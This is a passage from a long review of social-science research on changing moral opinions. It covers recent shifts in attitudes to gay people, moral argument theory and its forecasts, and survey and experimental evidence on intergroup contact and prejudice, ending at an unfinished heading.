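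The average preference for straight people had been falling since 2007, but between 2021 and 2024 it rose by 10% on the explicit measure and 9% on the implicit one. Both increases were smaller than they sound. The explicit average was already close to zero, and it rose by only about 0.01 on the seven-point scale, less than a hundredth of an SD.

Changes within political groups were much bigger than the change in that average. Conservatives' explicit preference for straight people rose from 0.82 to 1.11, or about 0.23 SD. Liberals, who already slightly preferred gay people, moved further in that direction, from −0.38 to −0.45.

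The youngest respondents also changed more than older ones, moving from −0.17 to −0.01 while older respondents moved from 0.24 to 0.27. (The paper puts the upper age limit for "young" at 20 in some places and 25 in others.) Young people had previously led the movement in the other direction, and by 2024 they still showed less preference for straight people than older respondents did. Among the young, conservative men (+0.27) and conservative women (+0.23) changed most, while liberals moved about 0.12 the opposite way. Those shifts roughly cancel out in a sample with at least twice as many liberals as conservatives, so young moderates, whom this breakdown omits, may also have moved a good deal.

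The respondents are volunteers, or people whose school or employer sent them to the site, not a cross-section of the country. Over the whole series, the people who took the sexuality test were 28 years old on average, two-thirds were women, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by almost three to one. Charlesworth and colleagues weighted the data so that every month had the same mix of age, gender, race, education and politics. They also checked that first-time visitors showed the same trends as everyone else. But weighting cannot correct for differences the site does not measure. If the conservative 19-year-olds who visited in 2024 came for different reasons from those who visited in 2021, the trend could be misleading, however large the sample. Gallup found a similar party split using ordinary polls, which makes the findings on conservatives more credible, but its published figures do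 not give the same support to the findings on the young.

### Proposed explanations of the decline

Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. The split between parties fits this, and so do Charlesworth and colleagues' state-level data. Explicit preference for straight people rose among conservatives in 37 of the 41 states with enough data, but among liberals in only 7 of 50. States that voted more heavily for Donald Trump in 2020 started with more bias but did not see larger increases (correlation 0.01). The pattern seems to reflect a national message reaching conservatives wherever they live more than local politics. It does not prove that leaders changed their followers' minds, because politicians also adjust their positions to match their voters' views.

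A second possible explanation is that hostility spread from the dispute over transgender people to attitudes to gay people. In Gallup's polls, the share who considered changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 46% in 2021 to 38% in 2026, and from 22% to 5% among Republicans. If hostility had spread, attitudes to transgender people should have worsened first. Charlesworth and colleagues tested whether a month's change in either attitude helped to predict later changes in the other. The two rose and fell together, but neither consistently changed first, and in the early part of the period attitudes to gay people seemed to change first. The test had only four years of monthly figures, which is not many, so hostility may still have spread.

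Google searches about the accusation that gay adults "groom" children rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Explicit preference for straight people was somewhat higher in months with more searches (a correlation of 0.33), but again there was no consistent sign that changes in searches came before changes in preference.

Charlesworth and colleagues prefer a broader explanation, suggesting that the pandemic, the cost of living and political conflict made people feel threatened, and that politicians and social media directed that feeling at outgroups. This would fit the rise in bias on all seven subjects, including age, disability and body weight, which no explanation specific to gay people would predict. But liberals lived through the same pandemic and price rises, and their explicit attitudes to gay people became more favourable. The dates do not match well either, since bias in the website's data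 began rising in mid-2020, while support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls did not peak until 2022. Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

The party explanation best fits the evidence on attitudes to gay people in particular, though nobody has isolated its effect. It also resembles Rosenfeld's account of 1992, except that political leaders are now pushing opinion in the opposite direction.

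### Forecasts of steady change

Until the late 2000s, many scholars thought nationwide same-sex marriage was so unlikely that campaigning for it might backfire. Rosenfeld points out that its supporters had lost nearly three dozen state referendums by then. Later forecasters overestimated future support. Extending Gallup's 1996–2022 trend to 2026 gives support of about 78%, 13 points too high.

Charlesworth and Banaji reported in 2022, in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, that trends from 2017 to 2020 had largely followed their forecasts from earlier data. Their models suggested that anti-gay bias could reach zero as early as 2022, according to QNotes' *Is Anti-LGBTQ Bias on the Rise in America*. Such models extend past patterns and contain no information about their causes.

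The central forecast for explicit attitudes to gay people at the end of 2024 was −0.01, but the actual figure was 0.08. Every monthly figure from 2021 to 2024 still fell inside the forecast's 95% interval, which was wide enough to allow for a reversal. With the new data included, the central forecast is that attitudes will take more than 200 years to become neutral. The interval now ranges from attitudes already being neutral to bias doubling in about 27 years.

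Cohort replacement is the steadier part of the trend, so it is easier to predict than change within cohorts. In Kranjac and Wagmiller's main estimates, replacement added about 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 points a year in the three successive periods. Change within cohorts went from −0.3 points a year to +0.9 and then +1.3, and it has probably been negative again since 2022. Anyone who forecasts steady change assumes that change within cohorts will keep its direction, but it has apparently reversed twice in fifty years. Replacement raises support only while new adults are more accepting than the people who die. If the shift among the young on the Project Implicit website is real and lasts, replacement will add less than it used to.

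## Why some moral opinions spread faster than others: comparisons across many issues

American opinion has moved much further on same-sex marriage than on most other questions in the General Social Survey. To explain why, researchers have to compare many issues at once. Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm proposed moral argument theory in 2015 as an explanation of this kind. The theory predicts which opinions will spread, and how fast, from the kinds of argument people can give for them.

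### From arguments to trends

The theory's classification of arguments comes from moral foundations theory, an account of moral concerns that Haidt helped to develop. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses six kinds of argument. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty concern what happens to individuals, such as the argument that we should not be cruel or deny someone their rights. Arguments about loyalty, authority and purity concern the group and its ideals, such as the argument that we should respect tradition or avoid doing anything disgusting.

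Liberals and conservatives both tend to say that harm and fairness matter to their moral judgments, but conservatives are much more likely than liberals to say the same of loyalty, authority and purity. When people argue about same-sex marriage, supporters mostly appeal to equal rights, and opponents to tradition or the will of God. A liberal opponent may find the case for equal rights persuasive, but a liberal supporter is unlikely to be moved by an appeal to tradition, so liberals should gradually shift towards support. Conservatives could go either way, but as more liberals become supporters, conservatives will hear the case for same-sex marriage more often and should start to shift too.

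A moral opinion can spread even if most arguments for it fail, as long as a few succeed and they outnumber the successful arguments against it. When both sides have strong arguments about harm and fairness, moral argument theory predicts little change in opinion. *Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country* (Souza, 2020) gives the example of abortion, where one side points to women who die in illegal clinics and the other to the killing of a child.

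### Measuring the argument advantage

Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, asked 568 Americans about 98 questions from the General Social Survey. Participants answered a question yes or no, then ticked which arguments on a list supported their answer. They also ticked the arguments they would expect from someone who had given the opposite answer.

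The argument advantage of "yes" is the share of harm, fairness and liberty arguments that a participant ticks for "yes" minus the share they tick for "no". *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) gives an example with four kinds of argument, counting violence separately from other harm. In this example, someone who ticks harm and fairness for "yes" but only liberty for "no" gives "yes" an advantage of 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The position's score is the average over all participants and can range from −1 to 1.

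The preprint *The Value Clarification Hypothesis* uses American scores that describe how people think a position can be defended, and a high score does not make the position right. The right of same-sex couples to marry has an advantage of 0.47, legal abortion for any reason is almost balanced at −0.01, and the view that children sometimes need a hard spanking is at −0.36.

### A small simulation

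Strimling and colleagues turned the theory into a mathematical model. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the position with the advantage, and *p* the share in the whole population. In each round, their equations come to:

change in *l* = *k*[*p* − *l* + *al*(1 − *p*)]

change in *c* = *k*(*p* − *c*)

Here *k* sets how often people hear an argument and accept it, and *a* is the size of the advantage, from 0 to 1. Both groups move towards the population average because people hear each side's arguments in proportion to how many hold that view. The extra term for liberals, *al*(1 − *p*), represents those who hear the case against their position and keep it, but would have switched if both sides' arguments had been equally persuasive.

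In this example, 2,000 liberals and 2,000 conservatives are each evenly split on an issue. Everyone hears one argument per round from a random person. An argument for the other side normally succeeds 10% of the time (*k* = 0.1), but an advantage of 0.5 for the position in favour halves the chance that a liberal will abandon it, to 5%. In the first round, 500 of the 1,000 liberal opponents hear the case in favour, and 50 switch. Of the 1,000 liberal supporters, 500 hear the case against, and 25 switch. Support among liberals therefore rises by 25 people. Among conservatives, 50 switch each way. The table shows what happens over more rounds.

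| Round | Liberals in favour | Conservatives in favour | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 61% | 52% | 56% |
| 20 | 69% | 57% | 63% |
| 40 | 80% | 69% | 75% |

In the model, conservatives have reached the level of support by round 40 that liberals had reached by round 20. This is how the model explains why today's conservatives are more liberal than yesterday's liberals, a question raised in Stockholm University's press release *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. If the advantage were only 0.1, overall support would reach about 55% by round 40.

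Real changes of mind on same-sex marriage were probably much more one-sided than the model implies. In the first round of the example, 175 people change sides to produce a net gain of 25, or seven changes for each person gained. At that rate, the rise of about seven points in support for same-sex marriage that Ekstam found over four years would require about 49 changes of side for every 100 people. Even with the largest possible advantage, an evenly divided population like this one would need three changes for each person gained. Kiley and Vaisey's panel analysis, however, found lasting individual change in no more than 5% of people on any item.

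### Forty-four years of American polls

In 2019 Strimling, Eriksson and two colleagues published a test on 74 moral issues from the General Social Survey. The position more popular among liberals had the argument advantage on 64 of them, according to Souza, whose thesis Strimling co-supervised. Public opinion had moved towards the liberal position on 58. The size of the advantage explained half of the variation in how opinion changed (a correlation of about 0.7).

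That is a strong result for a measure that contains no information about the issues' history, campaigns or laws. Other American analyses also found a close relationship. The correlation was 0.61 across 27 issues in Eriksson and colleagues' study and 0.79 across 35 policies in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*. These results are not independent confirmations, though, because they cover much the same period in the same country.

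All these tests were of trends that had already happened. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) registered forecasts before the next General Social Survey results came out. They got the direction of change right for 68% of 60 questions, compared with 60% for extending past trends. Their forecasts explained only 13% of the variation in the size of the changes. The typical error was about 5.4 percentage points, barely better than the 5.7 points from assuming no change.

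Unexpected events disrupted the test of the forecasts. The pandemic moved the survey from face-to-face interviews to the web, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. George Floyd was murdered between the two surveys, and the attack on the US Capitol happened during the second. When the researchers excluded 14 questions related to those events, the forecasts were right about the direction of change 76% of the time and explained 39% of the variation. But they had not planned that exclusion in advance, so the weaker results for the full set of questions are the fairer test.

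### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

For the 2025 study, Strimling and colleagues used two sets of international surveys going back to the 1980s. They asked 965 people in Greece and the United States to rate the arguments, and the two countries' scores were almost identical. The preregistered analysis covered 25 issues. The correlation between argument advantage and opinion change was 0.87 across ten issues in 50 societies, and 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.83) across the other 15 issues in 14 societies. With all the available data, covering 33 issues and 94 societies, the correlation was 0.63.

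Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and grew fastest. The odds that a person considered homosexuality justifiable rose by a factor of about 1.9 per decade, enough to raise support from 30% to 45%. Opinions also moved faster toward the side with the advantage in societies where people relied more on harm and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity. The theory predicts this, but the result was much less certain.

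The theory failed most clearly on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Equal rights had an advantage of 0.47, about the same as accepting unmarried couples who live together, yet support fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the number of migrants had grown and that people worried about the economic and social consequences, which their list of moral arguments does not cover. That is plausible, but changing circumstances can affect any issue, and the theory cannot predict which ones they will affect.

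There were other misses. In the full data, opinion moved in the predicted direction on 19 issues and in the opposite direction on 11. On the remaining three, either the advantage or the change was zero. Many of the misses involved a small advantage or a tiny change, so it is fairer to look at the 19 issues with an advantage of at least 0.2 for one side. Twelve of these concern sex, marriage, gender roles or abortion, and opinion moved as predicted on all twelve. The other seven were much less predictable:

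| Position | Argument advantage | Change per decade (log odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Protest marches should be allowed | 0.39 | +0.14 |
| Protest meetings should be allowed | 0.38 | +0.07 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | +0.53 |
| Legal immigrants should have equal rights | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake | 0.31 | −0.06 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | +0.14 |
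| Workers should follow instructions they disagree with | −0.32 | 0.00 |

The prediction was right on three of the seven issues and wrong on three, and opinion on the other did not change. That is too few issues to be conclusive, but the pattern suggests another explanation for the overall correlation. If religion lost influence in many of these societies, people may have dropped religious objections to homosexuality, divorce and premarital sex together, without hearing a better argument on any of them. Lee and Mutz found that Americans who began attending religious services less often also became more supportive of same-sex marriage. The American polls are better evidence for the theory on this point, since they include many questions about race, free speech and the police.

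### Do the arguments come first?

People may also choose arguments to suit a view they already hold, as Haidt's model suggests. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes seven studies of this by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues, with 3,431 American participants. People on both sides of the debate over decriminalising sex work said that harm was very important to their position. But how much they cared about harm in general did not predict which side they were on. Caring about fairness predicted support, and caring about purity predicted opposition. The results for abortion were similar.

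Morgenroth and colleagues then gave people claims about the effects of decriminalisation. Opponents who read that it would increase harm rated harm as highly important to their view. Those who read that it would reduce harm still opposed it, but they rated harm as less important and put more weight on other concerns, such as purity.

This is a problem for moral argument theory, because a position's advantage may partly measure how skilfully its supporters have learned to defend it. Other results from the same research fit the theory better. Fairness did predict support for decriminalisation, and both Democrats and Republicans thought harm arguments would be the most convincing to their political opponents. An insincere argument can still persuade the listener. An experiment by Jansson and Strimling found that harm, fairness and liberty arguments were generally more persuasive, especially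 to liberals.

Strimling's group replies that people on opposite sides largely agree about which arguments fit which positions. Vartanova and colleagues compared the two sides' ratings using a coefficient that equals 1 when they are identical. Among Americans it was 0.82, close to the 0.85 expected from perfect agreement, given the size of the samples. In Britain it was 0.73, against an expected 0.78. Agreement was weaker in Israel (0.57 against 0.69) and Brazil (0.53 against 0.72). Eriksson and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.92 between advantage scores calculated from liberals' answers and those calculated from conservatives' answers.

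These results make it unlikely that the scores merely reflect each side's good opinion of itself. They do not show that the arguments came before the change in opinion, because after decades of public debate each side knows what the other usually says. Supporters of a view that was already becoming more popular could have developed better harm and fairness arguments for it, and opponents would recognise those too. Ruling this out would require ratings from before the trends began. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

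If discussion spreads the advantaged positions, liberals who discuss politics more should be more likely to hold them. Eriksson and colleagues found this pattern in two American surveys, with odds about 13% higher for each standard deviation increase in discussion frequency. Among conservatives, there was no effect in one survey and a small effect in the opposite direction in the other. But liberals who often talk about politics may differ in other ways, such as how closely they follow what other liberals think. The study controlled for education and media use, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

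The assumption that liberals and conservatives respond to different arguments is also disputed. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale had people in Britain and the United States compare moral violations instead of rating abstract principles. They argue that the two groups' intuitions are much alike. The drift in the model would disappear if liberals found purity arguments as persuasive as harm arguments. It would continue if both groups found harm arguments more persuasive, and conservatives would no longer need liberals to move first.

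### When a trend reverses

The decline in support for same-sex marriage since 2022 is harder for the theory to explain than a slow rise would be. Adding the model's two groups together gives the change in overall support in each round:

change in *p* = *kqal*(1 − *p*)

where *q* is the liberal share of the population. None of these quantities can be negative, so overall support for an advantaged position can never fall. Support among conservatives cannot fall either while it is below support among liberals. Yet among Republicans, who were already less supportive than Democrats, it fell by 18 points in four years.

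Strimling and colleagues argued in 2022 that events and politicians' statements can move opinion for a time, but that arguments push it steadily in one direction and prevail over longer periods. Stockholm University likewise acknowledged in its press release that positions based on loyalty, authority or purity can gain support temporarily. But a temporary setback can last a long time. Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures show that Americans who were already adults became less accepting of same-sex relations between 1973 and 1991. If the argument advantage was the same then as now, it did not prevail among them for 18 years.

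The advantage may not have stayed the same, however. Opponents of gay rights can also use harm arguments, such as the accusation that gay adults "groom" children. If such arguments became more common, or people saw them as more relevant, the view that same-sex relations are acceptable would lose some of its advantage, and the opposing view could even gain one. The theory could then explain a reversal, but only without the assumption that the arguments stay fixed, and researchers would have to explain why the arguments changed.

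Repeated ratings of the same arguments could show whether this has happened. A simpler test is to compare new survey results with existing forecasts. In 2022, Strimling and colleagues published forecasts for 102 American moral opinions up to 2030, using survey data from no later than 2018. If the recent decline in support for gay rights is temporary, support should start rising again. The longer it stays below the forecasts, the less plausible it is that the decline is temporary.

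## Contact between groups: what surveys show

The contact explanation grew out of racial desegregation in the United States and has been studied for much longer than moral argument theory. *Contact Ruptures* (Meleady, Shulman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1946 study in which White merchant seamen had more positive racial attitudes the more voyages they had made with Black crewmates. A few years later, another team found that White residents of integrated public housing had better attitudes to Black people than White residents of segregated housing did.

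### Allport's conditions

Allport built on these studies in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He proposed that contact could reduce prejudice when members of the two groups have equal status in the situation, share common goals, cooperate to reach them, and have the support of law, custom or the authorities. An ethnically mixed football team can meet all four conditions, but a householder and a cleaner from another ethnic group lack equal status, however often they talk. Allport made an exception for prejudice "deeply rooted in the character structure" of a person.

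Later researchers proposed several ways contact might work. People may learn facts that contradict a stereotype, feel less anxious about the next meeting after one they dreaded goes well, or start to see events from the other person's side. Friendship can do all of this, and it usually meets Allport's conditions, since friends tend to be equals who do things together. But some of these routes affect moral attitudes more directly than others. Empathy with a refugee could change what someone thinks refugees are owed, while feeling less nervous around refugees might only make conversation easier.

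### The 2006 meta-analysis

Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, combined 515 studies, which included 713 separate samples and about 250,000 people in 38 countries. People with more contact were less prejudiced in 94% of the samples. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was about −0.21, so contact was associated with about 4% of the variation in prejudice (0.21² = 0.044). This correlation is equivalent to a difference in prejudice of about 0.43 standard deviations between a group with more contact and a group with less.

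Contact was usually associated with reduced prejudice even when it did not meet Allport's conditions, but the reduction was larger when it did. Pettigrew and Tropp also concluded that the effects generalise from the people met to their whole group, to other situations and even to outgroups not involved in the contact.

Müller and colleagues point out that only 5% of the studies were true experiments. Most of the others measured how much contact people already had, which creates a selection problem because people who dislike a group tend to avoid it. Pettigrew and Tropp thought selection could not explain their result, partly because the more rigorous studies found larger effects. However, *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, a later review of randomised trials, reports "much more equivocal" results.

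### Two people who never change

Researchers tried to get round the selection problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. Their usual tool was the cross-lagged panel model, which predicts a person's attitude at the second survey (*A*₂) from their attitude and their contact at the first (*A*₁ and *C*₁):

*A*₂ = α*A*₁ + β*C*₁

If β is positive, people who had more contact at the first survey have better attitudes at the second than people who started with the same attitude but had less contact. Researchers took this as evidence that contact improves attitudes.

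Anna and Ben are two hypothetical respondents. Anna normally spends 8 hours a week with friends from an outgroup and rates her warmth towards the group at 70 out of 100. Ben normally spends 2 hours and rates his at 50. Neither of them really changes, but their answers fluctuate, as most people's do. At the first survey, both happen to answer 60. A year later, their answers are back to 70 and 50. A researcher using the older model would see two people with the same initial attitude, one of whom had more contact and ended up 20 points warmer. The researcher would naturally conclude that contact had caused the difference.

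The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model avoids this mistake. It needs at least three surveys to estimate each person's own average for contact and for attitude (the random intercepts), and then applies the same equation to deviations from those averages. Anna's 8 hours and Ben's 2 hours are normal for them, so both have a contact deviation of zero, and their return to 70 and 50 does not count as an effect of contact. If Anna spent 12 hours a week with these friends one year and her warmth was above 70 the next, that would count as evidence of an effect.

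This method, like Lee and Mutz's fixed-effects model, separates change within a person from lasting differences between people, such as in authoritarianism, which can make someone both avoid outgroups and dislike them. It does not control for causes that vary over time, such as a move to a big city.

### Reanalysing the old surveys

Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact*, applied both models to 31 datasets from 21 published studies, covering 33,348 participants. They also used a third, the full-forward model, which adds people's answers from earlier surveys to the older model's equation. The table shows their average estimates, on a scale close to that of a correlation, with 95% confidence intervals.

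| Estimate | Positive or unspecified contact | Negative contact |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.054 (0.032 to 0.075) | −0.060 (−0.102 to −0.017) |
| Full-forward model | 0.019 (−0.026 to 0.065) | −0.041 (−0.083 to 0.001) |
| Random-intercept model, within-person | 0.008 (−0.006 to 0.021) | −0.028 (−0.067 to 0.010) |
| Random-intercept model, between people | 0.31 (0.21 to 0.41) | −0.33 (−0.62 to −0.04) |

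People who generally had more positive contact had clearly better attitudes. But when someone had more contact than usual, their attitude at the next survey was, on average, hardly better than usual.

For positive contact, the within-person interval lies below the older model's estimate of 0.054, which is good evidence that the estimate was too high. Both full-forward intervals and the within-person interval for negative contact include the older model's estimates, so these results are compatible with either no effect or the small effect that researchers had reported before.

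Contact can also have real effects in some places even if the average is near zero. Of 207 within-person estimates, 27 were statistically significant in the direction that contact theory predicts and only 6 in the opposite direction. If contact had no effect and nothing else interfered, the two numbers should be about equal, although many of the estimates come from the same datasets and are not independent. Individual studies could easily have missed an effect. Friehs and colleagues calculate that only about a quarter of the data came from samples large enough to detect effects of the usual size. Most of the studies surveyed school or university students, so they provide less evidence about older adults.

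### Contact and policy views in New Zealand

Most of these datasets measured feelings towards an outgroup. *Does Intergroup Contact Foster Solidarity With the Disadvantaged?* (Sengupta, Reimer and colleagues, 2023) measured something closer to a moral attitude. It used annual surveys from 2011 to 2017 of more than 22,000 New Zealanders of European descent. Participants reported how many hours they had spent with Māori friends in the past week. They also said whether they supported protests for Māori rights, cultural policies such as teaching the Māori language in primary schools, and reparative policies such as reserving places for Māori students to study medicine.

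People who generally spent more time with Māori friends were more supportive on all three measures, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.30. But spending more time than usual with them in one year did not predict greater support the next. The largest estimate implies that an extra ten hours a week would raise support for protests by about 0.01 points on a seven-point scale. A second analysis, which used the frequency of positive interactions instead of hours with friends, found stronger correlations across people, from 0.31 to 0.47, but again no sign of within-person change a year later.

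Sengupta and colleagues note that an earlier analysis of data from the same survey found some evidence that contact had made White New Zealanders warmer towards ethnic minorities. If both results are right, contact made White New Zealanders feel slightly warmer towards Māori without changing what they thought Māori were owed. The Norwegian soldiers who shared rooms with minority recruits showed a similar pattern.

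### Could the surveys have missed the effect?

The 2026 reanalysis, whose team includes many of the researchers who ran the original studies, does not conclude that contact theory is wrong. The team and other contact researchers suggest several reasons these surveys might miss a real effect.

Contact may affect prejudice so quickly that surveys spaced far apart miss the effect. Shulman, Meleady and colleagues (2025), in *Fluctuations in Prejudice Do Not Track Fluctuations in Ordinary Contact*, compare the problem to studying food and blood sugar. Eating affects blood sugar within about an hour, so a researcher who compared one month's food with the next month's blood sugar would probably find no effect. They therefore ran three studies with much shorter intervals, each with about 1,000 White British adults who answered five surveys. The surveys were a day apart in the first study, a week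 apart in the second and a month apart in the third.

In all three studies, people who generally had more contact with ethnic minorities were less prejudiced. People's contact also changed over time, and these changes accounted for 43% of the variation in contact in the daily study. But of the 12 tests of whether a change in overall contact predicted a change in prejudice at the next survey, none was statistically significant. Contact may still have effects that disappear within hours, but these would not explain a lasting change of view.

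A second possibility is that first contact, or a sudden large increase in contact, matters much more than an extra conversation with a familiar group. The seamen and tenants of the 1940s had gone from segregation to living or working together. Meleady and colleagues looked for modern equivalents by following 429 British students through their first year at university and 373 students through a year abroad. Attitudes improved most among students whose positive or close contact with people of other nationalities increased most, while increases in casual contact made no difference.

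These results are weaker support than they seem. Contact became more frequent in both groups, but average attitudes got worse among the first-year students and did not change among those abroad. Negative contact also increased, which may have offset the benefits of positive contact. Meleady and colleagues measured the changes in contact and attitude over the same period, so they acknowledge that they cannot tell which came first. Students who came to like their new classmates may have sought them out more.

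Górska and Tausch provide better evidence about the order of events. They surveyed Polish adults after more than a million Ukrainians had arrived in the country. Increases in friendship with Ukrainians predicted greater support for collective action on their behalf two weeks later, but increases in overall contact did not. Friehs and colleagues also expect large effects when people first have contact with minorities whose identity is not visible. Lee and Mutz's results on Americans who gained a gay friend or relative would fit this expectation.

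Contact may also have had its effect before the first survey. Anna's usual warmth of 70 might be the result of twenty years of friendship with members of the outgroup, but the random-intercept model would still count it as a lasting difference between her and Ben because it did not change during the study. A null within-person result from a stable setting is therefore evidence that ordinary fluctuations in contact do little, but much weaker evidence about how people's attitudes formed.

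People like Anna may instead have been more open to begin with. In a study of White British adults by Hodson and Meleady, authoritarianism and a preference for hierarchy between groups could explain the link between people's usual contact and their usual attitudes. But long experience of contact might also have influenced those traits. Surveys that begin after people's habits have settled cannot separate these explanations.

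### Negative contact and perceived injustice

Many researchers have reported that bad encounters worsen attitudes more than good ones improve them. In the 2026 reanalysis, however, the estimates for positive and negative contact were similar in size. Negative contact also has its own selection problem, because people who already dislike a group may be quicker to take offence or more likely to remember an encounter as unpleasant.

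Negative contact seems to depend less than positive contact on the kind of person someone is. In Shulman and colleagues' daily study, 76% of the variation in negative contact was within people rather than between them, compared with 50% for positive contact. But neither positive nor negative contact reliably predicted later prejudice. Across the three studies, the researchers ran 24 tests of whether either kind of contact predicted prejudice at the next survey, and one was significant, about as many as chance would produce.

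Researchers have mostly studied how contact changes advantaged groups' views of disadvantaged ones, but it may also affect how disadvantaged people see their own position. Members of a minority who have friendly relations with the majority may see discrimination as less common or less deliberate, and protest as less necessary. Critics call this an "ironic" effect, because a method intended to improve relations between groups could weaken support for reducing inequality between them.

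Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact*, combined 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups. Those with more contact perceived slightly less injustice (a correlation of −0.07), were slightly less supportive of policies to help their group (−0.07) and were perhaps less inclined to take collective action (−0.06, with an interval that includes zero). These associations vary a lot between studies. Reimer and Sengupta estimate that 31% of studies would find that people with more contact perceive more injustice. The link with perceiving less injustice was stronger in studies of adults that measured direct, positive contact (−0.13).

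The evidence that contact causes any of this is weak. Researchers surveyed 126 of the 140 samples only once, so people who perceive a lot of injustice may make fewer friends in the advantaged group. Negative contact may also explain the correlation, because people with more positive contact tend to have less negative contact, and those with more negative contact perceive more injustice. When Reimer and Sengupta took negative contact into account, the correlation between positive contact and perceived injustice shrank to −0.05, with an interval that included zero, and the links with collective action and policy support disappeared. Friendly contact may have little effect of its own on these views, while insults and unfair treatment give people a reason to think their group is badly treated.

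Even if friendly contact does make people perceive less injustice, critics and supporters of contact could disagree about whether that is a loss. Someone with more friends in the majority might be overlooking discrimination, or might have overestimated it before. The studies measured how much injustice people perceived but did not independently measure how much they faced.

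## Contact between groups: what randomised experiments show

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem in surveys of contact by randomly assigning who meets whom. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, found 61 experiments that brought members of different groups together in person. More than 70% of them were published after 2010. Some of the best-known experiments used sports teams, army rooms and classrooms.

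### Teammates and strangers

*Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) reports an experiment with Christians whom ISIS had driven from their homes. Many of them believed that Muslim neighbours had helped the attackers. Mousa recruited 42 Christian amateur football teams in two cities for two-month leagues and randomly assigned each team three extra players, either all Christians or all Muslims who had also fled ISIS. Mousa compared Christians on the two kinds of team.

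| Outcome | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
|---|---|
| Trains with Muslims at least once a week, six months later | +49 percentage points |
| Votes for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize | +26 points |
| Willing to join a mixed team next season | +13 points |
| Attends a mixed dinner, uses a restaurant voucher in mainly Muslim Mosul, or gives $1 to a neutral charity instead of a church | No detectable effect on any of the three |
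| Comfort with Muslim neighbours; blaming Muslims for Christian suffering | No detectable effect on either |
| Belief in national unity | +0.43 SD |

The 49-point effect is very large, though some of it may come from players staying with their old team out of habit. Habit cannot explain all of it, because 15% of the mixed teams later recruited Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood. The lack of effect away from football is also hard to interpret. Voting for a sportsmanship prize takes little effort, while the restaurant was a 40-minute drive away in a city that ISIS had held. Christians may have become a little warmer towards Muslims in general, but not enough to make that trip.

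The rise in belief in national unity came mainly from greater agreement with the statement that dividing Iraq into ethnic and religious groups is arbitrary. Players could apparently accept this principle without feeling more comfortable about having Muslim neighbours.

Lowe ran a similar experiment on caste in India, randomly assigning men to single-caste or mixed-caste cricket teams, or to no team. When the players later picked teammates for a future match, those whose teammates had all come from other castes chose about 50% more other-caste players than men from single-caste teams did. They also traded and made friends more with other-caste players from different teams. These effects were weaker, and Lowe does not count them as evidence of changed behaviour outside the village's social network. He does not say in his review how long they lasted.

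### Shared rooms and shared classes

In the Norwegian army experiments, recruits shared randomly assigned rooms for eight weeks of boot camp. They spent more than a thousand hours together, compared with a median of one hour in Lowe's review of 41 experiments. They also had equal rank, common goals, a need to cooperate and officers in charge, so the setting met all of Allport's conditions.

In the experiment on ethnicity, by Finseraas and Kotsadam, soldiers with minority roommates came to think better of immigrants' work ethic but did not change their views on welfare rights. They were also no more likely to say that immigrants make Norway a better place to live. In the other experiment, by Dahl and two colleagues, men who shared rooms with women became more egalitarian about gender, but the effect had disappeared six months later.

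*Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (Scacco and Warren, 2018) reports an experiment in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of deadly riots between Christians and Muslims. The researchers sampled 849 young Christian and Muslim men from poor neighbourhoods and randomly chose who would get a place on a 16-week computer course. They also randomised whether each student's class was mixed or single-religion, and whether his learning partner shared his religion. The course contained no messages about peace, so participants had less reason to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

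Four to six weeks after the course, men from the mixed classes agreed with negative stereotypes as much as before. But they discriminated less than men from single-religion classes in games played for real money, such as one in which a player divides a sum between himself and someone else. Most of this difference arose because men from single-religion classes discriminated considerably more than men who had not taken the course. Men from mixed classes discriminated only slightly less than men who had not taken it.

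Time spent only with one's own group may therefore have made discrimination worse. Lowe also reports that men from single-religion classes gave more money to people of both religions, with a bigger increase for their own. Suppose a man without training gives 40 to someone of his own religion and 30 to someone of the other, while a man from a single-religion class gives 55 and 35. The gap doubles from 10 to 20, but the person of the other religion still receives more than before. This is worse if the concern is unequal treatment, but perhaps not if it is how much the other group receives.

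The Nigerian result also affects how to interpret other experiments, because many compare mixed teams only with single-group teams. Any difference could arise because mixed teams help or because single-group teams do harm. Lowe found five experiments that could distinguish these explanations. On average, contact within one's own group reduced prejudice by 0.03 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.13. The harm seen in Kaduna does not appear to be typical, but five experiments are too few to be sure.

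### Why the averages differ

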